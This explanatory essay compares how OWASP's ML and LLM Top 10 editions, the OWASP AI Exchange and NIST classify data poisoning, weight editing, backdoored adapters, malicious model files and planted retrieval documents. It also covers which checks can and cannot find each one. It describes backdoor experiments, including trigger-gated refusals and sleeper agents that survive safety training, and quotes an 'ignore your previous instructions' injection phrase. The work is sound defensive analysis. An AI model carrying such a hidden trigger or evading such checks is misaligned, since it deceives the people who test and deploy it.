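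The insider's fine-tuning examples also clearly fall under data poisoning. OWASP mentions bribed labellers under ML02, and the LLM definitions cover fine-tuning data regardless of who manipulates it. If the examples came from an outside contractor, the supply-chain entry would apply too. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that there is less research on how practical this would be.

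The researchers also tested fine-tuning, training Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. A given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well whether mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor, so a company whose employee had done this would probably see nothing unusual in its tests.

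### Altered weights

Mithril Security, an AI security company, produced the best-known example of a model with edited weights published under a lookalike name. For *PoisonGPT* (2023), it started with GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. It used the ROME editing method to make the model output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark.

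The attack falls under two entries in the ML list. Editing the weights is Model Poisoning (ML10), and getting someone to use the edited model in place of the real one is a supply-chain attack (ML06). If the victim then trained the model further, Transfer Learning Attack (ML07) would be a reasonable third choice.

The LLM list has always put PoisonGPT mainly under supply chain, although OWASP also cites it in the references for its poisoning entry. The 2026 poisoning entry probably fits too, because it extends to model distribution and Mithril distributed a corrupted model.

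A hash check would expose the fake file only if the user compared it with a hash from EleutherAI itself, because a hash published on the lookalike account's page would match the file there. A user who had noticed the missing letter in the account's name would have little need for the check.

Backdoored adapters are a newer problem, and neither draft 0.3 of the ML list nor version 1.1 of the LLM list mentions adapters. They come close to ML06 (AI Supply Chain Attacks) because an adapter changes the behaviour of a model that a system uses, and to ML07 (Transfer Learning Attack) because adapters are usually made by fine-tuning. In version 1.1, the nearest match was the advice on third-party models under LLM05 (Supply Chain Vulnerabilities).

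A backdoored adapter clearly fits the 2025 supply-chain entry, which names adapters. In the 2026 edition, it also fits Data and Model Poisoning, because that entry includes "fine-tuning subversion", which is how an attacker would make such an adapter. Supply Chain still covers how the adapter reaches the victim.

*Sleeper Cell* (2026) reports that a tool-using model could carry a hidden malicious behaviour and still perform well on harmless tasks. High benchmark scores would therefore be poor evidence that a shared adapter is safe.

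The third way to alter weights is to replace them inside the organisation that uses the model, which involves no download. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to summarise patient notes, tests it, and stores the approved weights in a registry. A technician with access to the registry then replaces the file, and the hospital's servers load the new one. The training data is clean, the supplier of the base model has done nothing wrong, and the test results are genuine, but the hospital is now running a model it has not tested.

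The ML list covers tampering with or replacing a model fairly well. ML10 covers manipulated parameters, and ML06, taken literally, covers replacing a model that a system uses, even though its title suggests an outside supplier. The LLM list covers these attacks less well. In version 1.1, the nearest match was the advice on secure repositories under LLM05, and in the 2025 edition, only the title of LLM04 fits.

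The hospital's case falls under Supply Chain in the 2026 edition if the "promoted" artifacts in Respan's summary include files moved into production; otherwise the attack still has no entry.

### Malicious files and planted documents

Security specialists call using a malicious model file a deserialization attack, because the harm happens while a program turns a stored file back into objects in memory. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* lists deserialization weaknesses among typical web application risks, which it contrasts with LLM risks such as influence over training. A malicious model file belongs with the older web application risks but arrives as part of a model, which may be why OWASP has had trouble classifying it.

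Neither OWASP list described this attack in 2023, although the supply-chain entries covered compromised software packages, which do similar damage. In the 2025 LLM edition, the attack fits both the "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning" entries.

In the 2026 edition, the attack appears to fall under Supply Chain. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* includes pickle files that execute code on loading in its summary of LLM04:2026, along with adapters and the pipelines that convert models between formats. Respan's emphasis on signatures and hashes is weaker evidence, because those checks would suit any altered file. HackerDNA's summary doesn't rule out a mention of the attack under poisoning, so "clear" in the table means that Supply Chain covers the attack and no published summary of the poisoning entry does.

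The content of a document planted in a retrieval store affects which entry the attack falls under. OWASP's AI Exchange gives an example in *4. Runtime conventional security threats*. Several customer-support agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker sends a support request that contains an invented return policy, and one agent saves a summary of it. Other agents then repeat the policy to customers until someone finds and removes the summary.

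This example contains a false statement but no hidden instruction. If the attacker had added a command such as "ignore your previous instructions", the attack would also be a prompt injection, which has ranked first in every edition of the LLM list since version 1.0. Without a command, the classification depends more on the edition. The ML list's nearest entry is Input Manipulation Attack (ML01), since the false text reaches the model as part of its input, but ML01 covers misleading inputs, not corrupted data stores. In version 1.1 of the LLM list, the nearest entry was Training Data Poisoning, though no model had trained on the false policy.

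In the 2025 edition, the attack fits both Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025) and the poisoning entry. Both entries still apply in the 2026 edition, where the poisoning entry is LLM05 and the vector entry, which SC Media lists ninth, is LLM09.

### Cases that changed entry

For the poisoned web pages and the insider's examples, only the number changed. The LLM code went from LLM03 to LLM04 to LLM05, but the entry was always the one on poisoning. The other five cases changed in substance:

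- Edited weights under a lookalike name stayed under supply chain and probably gained poisoning as a second entry in 2026.
- The backdoored adapter went from no entry to supply chain in 2025, and then to both supply chain and poisoning.
- The replaced weights in a company's registry had no entry in 2023 or 2025 and may have one under supply chain in 2026.
- The malicious model file went from no entry to both entries in 2025, and then apparently to supply chain alone.
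- The planted document went from a doubtful case of training data poisoning to an entry on retrieval, with poisoning as a second choice.

A code without a year could hide the malicious model file's move from poisoning to supply chain. A company might have filed one incident under poisoning in 2025 and a similar one under supply chain in 2026, and both would be recorded as "LLM04".

None of these moves reflects a change in the attack. An attacker could have used the same pickle file in all three years. A rise in incidents under one entry may therefore come partly from OWASP's new wording, and anyone counting incidents over several years would need to reclassify the older ones.

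### How the AI Exchange sorts the same attacks

The AI Exchange, OWASP's longer guide, isn't limited to ten entries. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* says the guide is over 300 pages long, describes a top 10 as "more for awareness", and warns that the LLM list is intentionally incomplete.

The Exchange uses "broad model poisoning" for any manipulation that changes a model's behaviour, and then divides it by route. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* describes three routes that an attacker can use before a model goes into service:

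- In *data poisoning*, the attacker manipulates the data the model learns from.
- In *direct development-time model poisoning*, the attacker leaves that data alone and manipulates the parameters, or the code, configuration or libraries that help to create the model.
- In *supply-chain model poisoning*, the attacker manipulates a trained model that someone else then obtains and uses.

The chapter on runtime threats adds a fourth, *direct runtime model poisoning*, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters inside the live system. It has a separate section on augmentation data, which is material an application adds to the model's input, such as retrieved documents or an agent's memory.

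| Case | Main place in the Exchange | Possible second place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Poisoned web pages | Data poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning, for a company that downloads the finished model |
| 2. Insider's fine-tuning examples | Data poisoning | None |
| 3. Edited weights under a lookalike name | Supply-chain model poisoning | None |
| 4. Backdoored adapter | Supply-chain model poisoning | None |
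| 5. Weights replaced in a company's registry | Direct development-time model poisoning | Direct runtime model poisoning, if the attacker alters the copy in use |
| 6. Malicious model file | Direct development-time model poisoning | Supply-chain model poisoning, if the file came from a hub |
| 7. Planted document | Augmentation data manipulation | Data poisoning |

The Exchange covers the replaced weights best. It unambiguously describes the hospital's case because it mentions both manipulating the storage of parameters and replacing the model with a completely different one. In guidance for AI agents, OWASP also recommends recording checksums of the approved weights after training, then comparing them before deployment and at every update. That would have exposed the technician's file, provided that he couldn't also change the recorded checksum.

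Adapters are also easy to place, because OWASP says suppliers can deliver models as fine-tuning artifacts such as LoRA modules. If the victim trains a poisoned model further, OWASP calls this a transfer learning attack in the Exchange and treats it as a form of supply-chain model poisoning. The ML list has a separate entry for it, ML07.

Sorting by route still leaves some overlap. OWASP counts it as data poisoning when an attacker changes a supplier's data, the supplier trains a model on that data, and the victim obtains the model. It also says that supply-chain model poisoning can happen through data poisoning. Both descriptions fit the same attack because the attacker alters data but the victim receives a model.

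The Exchange also uses "supply chain" more broadly than usual. OWASP points out that data and models may come from other departments, so the supply chain can include the organisation itself. This is sensible advice for a large company, where one team often relies on another's dataset without checking it, but it makes insiders harder to distinguish from suppliers. If the hospital's records department prepared the fine-tuning examples and its AI team trained on them, the insider's attack would count as a supply-chain problem too.

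The planted document fits in two places here, as it does in the LLM list. OWASP's definition of data poisoning includes data for in-context learning, which means information that the model gets along with a question. OWASP also gives the same attack its own section under runtime threats, and acknowledges that the two are "very similar". The runtime section is more useful for an investigation because it recommends recording who or what wrote each item in an agent's memory, and when. With such a record, the support company could trace the invented return policy to the request that introduced it.

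Malicious model files fit the Exchange's scheme less well. OWASP mentions deserialization attacks under direct development-time model poisoning, but it says broad model poisoning affects the model's behaviour, which a malicious file may leave unchanged. The practical advice appears under supply-chain management and is more specific than anything in the 2025 LLM list. OWASP recommends scanning the file for suspicious instructions, listing the model's layers without loading it, and running it in isolation while watching for unexpected system calls or network activity.

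The Exchange has kept the same routes and changed its wording less than the LLM list has. An earlier OWASP snapshot calls the second route "development-environment model poisoning", a name that still appears in the current introduction. OWASP has updated the links to the LLM list, so the data poisoning section now links to LLM05:2026 as well as ML02:2023. The section on direct development-time model poisoning links to neither list, although ML10 would be an obvious match.

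Some of the Exchange's advice on poisoned models rests on limited evidence for LLMs. OWASP suggests removing backdoors from a model that someone else trained by pruning it (deleting parts of the network it doesn't need) or training it further on clean data. One such method, selective amnesia, makes the model forget both its normal task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task. OWASP reports that this can work with about 0.1% of the original training data and is about 30 times faster than training from scratch, but the speed figure comes from MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. The sleeper agent experiments, in which backdoors in language models survived further safety training, are a reason for caution.

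OWASP also recommends adding enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results count against this for LLMs, since much larger amounts of clean data made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Clean training after the poisoning did weaken the German-language backdoor, so when the model sees the clean data may matter more than its proportion.

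OWASP also suggests splitting the data at random among several models and ignoring any model that disagrees with the rest, which might work better. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over five models, each would train on about 50, and the attack failed even with 100 in the pre-training experiments. However, the attacker could respond by planting 1,250 documents, and few developers would pay to pre-train five large models to use one. The method is more realistic for small fine-tuning jobs, where training is cheap.

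## What did the regrouping gain and lose for someone deciding where to look?

The combined entry makes it easier to recognise that a model may be compromised, but harder to work out how it happened. It therefore suits a team that only needs to limit the damage better than one that has to find the cause and stop it from coming back.

### Symptoms and evidence

An investigation usually starts with a model's answers, which rarely show what an attacker altered. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends one insurer whenever a customer mentions a certain town. Poisoned fine-tuning examples, edited weights or a bad adapter could all cause this. If data poisoning and model poisoning had separate entries, the bank would have to guess which one to read first.

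Inspecting a model does not always show whether its training data was poisoned. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, describes research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the investigator assumes something about the attack. A preference learned from planted examples can look just like one learned from legitimate examples.

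However, similar symptoms alone don't justify joining the two. A false document in the bank's retrieval store or a prompt injection could lead to the same recommendation, yet OWASP gives each its own entry. If OWASP merged every group of risks with similar symptoms, the LLM list would need far fewer than ten entries.

The bank can also examine more than the chatbot's answers. If it still has the original model file, it can subtract the original weights from the current ones. A single ROME edit leaves a rank-one difference in one layer (apart from rounding) and none anywhere else. A merged LoRA adapter leaves low-rank differences, usually in many layers. Poisoned examples leave no such pattern, because they change the same weights as the clean examples around them. But the examples themselves are still evidence if someone has kept the dataset.

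### Remedies

The next argument for joining the categories is that the remedy is often the same. Whatever the attacker altered, the bank takes the model out of service and replaces or retrains it. For backdoors planted by model poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues refer readers to the techniques they describe for poisoned data, such as pruning the model or training it further.

Measures that limit the damage depend even less on the cause. *General controls*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, lists controls for unwanted model behaviour, whether it comes from an attack, outdated data or an engineer's mistake. They include restricting what a model can do and requiring a person to approve risky actions. With those limits in place, finding the cause of the chatbot's strange preference is less urgent.

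The cause does matter when the bank chooses which version to go back to. If someone replaced the file after the bank approved it, the bank can reload the approved copy within minutes. If the training data was bad, the approved copy has the same backdoor, and retraining on the same data would probably bring it back, so the bank would first have to find the poisoned examples. "Replace or retrain" is sound advice in both cases, but choosing the wrong one either wastes weeks on unnecessary retraining or restores the backdoor.

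OWASP recommends tracking versions of the code, configuration, training data and model together, so that a team can trace a fault and roll back. These records are most useful to a team that considers data and weights as separate possible sources of the fault.

### Few headings, ten places

Many teams that build applications on LLMs never train a model, so a long list of training attacks would be of little use to them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the application security vendor Mend.io, calls OWASP's preference for consolidation over new categories "the right editorial call". It advises teams to classify each AI component by what it can do, such as call tools or write to other systems, rather than by which OWASP list covers it. A team that does this needs the Top 10 mainly as a reminder.

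Adding an entry to the list of ten also means removing another. If OWASP had split Data and Model Poisoning in 2026 and changed nothing else, the tenth entry, Improper Output Handling, would have dropped off. That entry covers applications that use a model's output without checking it enough, a problem almost any developer can do something about. A separate entry on edited weights would have been relevant to fewer people.

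But the combined entry doesn't serve application teams especially well either. In the 2025 edition, teams that follow its title find advice meant mostly for people who train models, while the advice on checking a downloaded file and its supplier is under Supply Chain.

Another reason to separate data poisoning from model poisoning is that different teams may be responsible for them. OWASP advises organisations to assign accountability for models and for data, and to distinguish the controls they must implement themselves from those that belong to a supplier. In a large company, one team may own the fine-tuning data and another the registry of approved models. If an incident is reported only as "data and model poisoning", the company can't tell from the report which team to call.

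OWASP could separate data poisoning from model poisoning without adding an entry to the list. The poisoning entry could have a short section on each, with its own checks and a link to Supply Chain where they overlap. The ten-entry limit doesn't explain why the 2025 poisoning entry has so little about model weights, because it restricts only the number of entries.

### What each check can find

The case for separation is strongest when it comes to checks, since most of them work against only some of the routes.

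| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash of a model file | A change made after the publisher signed or hashed the file | Poisoning before that point; a dishonest publisher |
| Hashes of a dataset | A difference between the curator's copy and the download | Records that were already bad when the curator hashed them |
| Review of training data | False labels and strange records | Edited weights; poisoned records that look normal |
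| Scan of a model file | Known ways of running code on loading | Harmful behaviour learned by the weights |
| Behaviour tests | Faults that the test inputs bring out | A backdoor whose trigger is not among the inputs |
| Search for backdoor triggers | Some short, fixed triggers | Triggers that depend on meaning or vary in form |
| Comparison with an earlier copy of the weights | Which layers changed | Faults that the earlier copy already had |
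| Tracing a fault to training records | The records behind a known fault | Faults that nobody has noticed; edited weights |

A valid signature can be misleading even when the publisher is honest. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains on several hundred planted web pages and then signs the model. Every customer who checks the signature will find it valid, because the file is the one the developer released.

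Dataset hashes have a similar limit. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that a dataset's provider publish them so that anyone downloading the data can detect a change, for example after an attacker has bought a domain that hosts some of it. This defends well against split-view poisoning, but it doesn't catch a page that was already false when the provider recorded its hash. It also flags pages that their owners have edited innocently.

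Reviewing the data can't reveal edited weights, because nothing is wrong with the data. It can also miss poisoned data. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker plants examples without changing their labels, so checking the labels turns up no errors. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks usually need more poisoned examples. They also report that filters work better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned, and less well against stealthy attacks.

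Most of the methods they describe for finding backdoors were designed for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. One method trains a second model to recognise backdoored models. This requires thousands of example models, which may be feasible for small image classifiers but hardly for large language models (LLMs). Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, is more practical for LLMs, though it needs access to the weights.

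After someone notices an attack on a model in use, an investigator can trace the bad output back to the training examples that caused it, a process Vassilev and colleagues call "poison forensics". This is the most useful check for deciding what to delete before retraining, but it requires the training data, which a company that downloaded the model usually doesn't have.

Neither data review nor file hashes would catch one attack in the taxonomy, the Dropout Attack. Developers often use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In this attack, someone manipulates that randomness to make the model less accurate on chosen classes. The training data is clean and nobody edits the finished weights, so a reviewer would have to look at the training code. Dividing the combined entry into "data" and "weights" would still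 leave that code uncovered.

### Do backdoors get lost?

OWASP considered a separate entry for backdoors in 2024, which might have made them more visible. Instead, the 2025 list includes them in its definition of data poisoning, between "vulnerabilities" and "biases". The entry's description and one of its scenarios mention triggers, but none of its ten recommendations does.

This is a problem because biases and backdoors call for different tests. If a support model is rude to customers with foreign names, a larger sample of ordinary conversations is likely to show it, but if the model is rude only after a secret phrase, a larger sample may only make the team overconfident, as test results could have in the sleeper agent experiments.

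A reasonable reply is that a list of risks doesn't have to be organized by effect. "Backdoor" describes what a compromised model does, and an attacker can create one through data, weights, an adapter or the model's structure. A separate entry for backdoors would overlap with both poisoning and supply chain, and much of its advice would repeat theirs, because a team can't do much to prevent backdoors except protect the routes by which they arrive.

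OWASP doesn't apply this principle consistently, though. Misinformation and Sensitive Information Disclosure are effects, and each has its own entry, so backdoors could have one too. The better objection is that a backdoor entry would displace another one.

A combined entry on data and model poisoning is a sensible place to explain backdoors, because a test for a secret phrase is much the same whether the attacker planted the phrase through examples or by editing weights. Readers miss backdoors more because OWASP wrote so little about them there than because it joined the two kinds of poisoning. One recommendation on triggers, with a warning that clean test results prove little, would have helped readers more than a separate title.

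### How NIST divides the same attacks

NIST's taxonomy gives data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning separate codes. Its index sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results or exposing private information. Supply-chain attacks also have a heading, although the term describes how an attacker reaches a system rather than what the attacker wants to achieve.

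Some attacks therefore appear more than once. In the index for predictive AI, which covers systems such as spam filters, model poisoning has separate codes for availability attacks, integrity attacks and supply-chain attacks. In the index for generative AI, backdoor poisoning is listed under both integrity and privacy. NIST's categories still overlap, as OWASP's do, but readers can at least see where.

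The chapters separate these categories less strictly than the codes do. In the chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues discuss data, backdoor and model poisoning together under "Poisoning Attacks". In the chapter on generative AI, they put data poisoning and model poisoning under "Supply Chain Attacks", probably because, as they point out, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. Most poisoning that affects someone building on an LLM therefore comes from outside their organisation.

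Unlike OWASP's lists, which treat poisoning and supply-chain compromise as separate entries, that arrangement makes the link between them clear. But it fits insiders badly, because an employee who poisons his own company's fine-tuning data is not a supplier in the usual sense.

NIST's list of attacker capabilities is more useful for deciding where to look. It names four things an attacker may be able to do:

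- Control some of the training data, which allows data poisoning.
- Control the model, for example through openly available weights or a fine-tuning service, which allows model poisoning.
- Control documents or web pages that the model reads while running, which allows indirect prompt injection.
- Send queries to the model, which allows direct prompt injection, among other attacks.

The altered insurance model, which fit awkwardly under OWASP's 2025 definition, counts as model poisoning in NIST's terms because the attacker controls the model and offers it to others. This is true even though he changed the weights using training data.

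The greater precision gives readers more to get through. The two indexes have 36 lines in total, including repeats, and the report by Vassilev and colleagues runs to more than 100 pages. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said that the index allows "fine-grain references to attacks and mitigations" and should help companies build products that check compliance. Those are good reasons for having many codes, but a developer with an hour to spare is better off with a Top 10. Anyone who builds a tool on the codes should also check for corrections, because the report's publication page has a June 2025 notice about an error on one of the index pages.

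### What is known about readers

None of the figures OWASP has published about the 2026 edition measures whether the regrouping helped anyone find a compromised model. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which shows interest in the list but not how people use it. The contributors' votes show which risks they consider most important, and the incident records show what reached public databases.

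Vendors' explanations offer a little anecdotal evidence of how people read the combined title. A10 Networks' *Data and Model Poisoning* defines the term as manipulation of training, fine-tuning or embedding data and doesn't mention altering a model directly. The software company Superblocks does the same in its summary of the 2026 entry, but the security company Indusface includes manipulation of a model's internal parameters. The first two definitions are close to OWASP's 2025 definition, so the omission may be due more to OWASP's wording than to the vendors' reading of it.

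People who aren't following OWASP's title also use "data poisoning" broadly. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* covers a job applicant's doctored résumé, corrupted public datasets and exposed keys to model repositories. An attacker with such a key might replace a model without altering any data.

A labelling study could measure the effect better. Researchers could give two groups of security staff the same incident reports, one group with the 2023 list and the other with the 2025 list, and ask each person to choose an entry and a first check. Agreement between people could mislead, because merging categories can raise it without anyone understanding the incidents better. Suppose two people label 100 incidents using separate categories for data and model poisoning. They agree on 60, and in 20 of the others one chooses data poisoning and the other model poisoning.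 Merging the two categories raises agreement to 80. The important measure is whether the first check each person chooses could have found the cause.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a furniture retailer wants an assistant that drafts replies to customers. Its engineers download an open base model and fine-tune it on 20,000 old support tickets, each with the reply staff sent. When the model runs, they load an adapter from a public hub to improve its Dutch. They also connect a retrieval store of product manuals and return policies.

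The table gives the 2025 code first, followed by the 2026 code or codes. The last column follows the 2025 text.

| Part | Who can write to it | Entry | First check | What a team reading only the poisoning entry would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher, someone who takes over its account, engineers with access to the retailer's copy | LLM03; LLM04 | Compare the file's hash with one from the publisher's own site | Signatures, hashes, lookalike accounts and edited weights |
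| Adapter | The person who uploaded it, the retailer's engineers | LLM03; LLM04 and LLM05 | Identify its maker, then test the model with and without it | Adapters as a risk |
| 20,000 tickets | Customers, support staff, a contractor who cleaned the data | LLM04; LLM05 | Look for unusual phrases that recur with unusual replies, and see who wrote them | Little, apart from some advice on auditing the contractor |
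| Retrieval store | Staff with editing rights, manufacturers who upload manuals | LLM08 and LLM04; LLM09 and LLM05 | Review recent changes and search for hidden text | Checks for hidden text, and logs of what the model retrieved |

The poisoning entry would serve this team well only on the tickets. A team that read only the supply-chain entry would check the model and adapter but might overlook tickets from its own customers. The 2026 poisoning entry appears to cover more of the retrieval store and the adapter, but the advice on signatures and hashes still seems to be under Supply Chain.

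The table also leaves out the software around the model. Indusface reports that in March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, through a single "poisoned" Python package. According to Indusface, this exposed more than 40,000 AI pipelines in 40 minutes. "Poisoned" here means malicious, and reviewing the retailer's tickets would not have revealed the package.

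Reading a sample of the tickets is a weaker check than it may seem. Suppose 50 of the 20,000 are poisoned and an engineer reads 400 at random, or 2%. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned ticket is about:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

But she also has to recognise it. If she would notice only one poisoned ticket in ten, because the rest look like ordinary complaints, the chance of finding the attack falls to about:

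1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

Searching all the tickets for repeated phrases would probably be a better use of her time.

Six weeks after launch, the assistant starts offering full refunds on used sofas whenever a customer writes "as agreed with Marieke". The engineers rerun the same message several times, changing one part of the system each time. The refund offer still appears with the retrieval store switched off or the adapter removed, but it disappears when they use the base model, which was not trained on the tickets. The cause is probably in the tickets, or in something that happened to the model during or after fine-tuning.

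The engineers next compare the hash of the fine-tuned model with the one they recorded straight after training. The two match, so nobody has replaced the file since then. They search the tickets and find the phrase in 50 of them, all with full refunds and all edited from the contractor's account. They remove these tickets and retrain. If the hashes had differed, they would have tested the approved copy first and might not have needed to retrain.

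This search is quick only because the team already knows the phrase and has kept the tickets. If the retailer had deleted them after training, it would have known that fine-tuning was the likely cause but not which tickets were responsible. However, support tickets contain personal data, and OWASP recommends deleting or anonymising data that an organisation no longer needs. A restricted copy, kept for as long as privacy law allows, would be a reasonable compromise.

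A team that had read only the poisoning entry might have searched the tickets first and, in this case, been right. But if the adapter had been the cause, the team could have searched all 20,000 tickets without finding anything.
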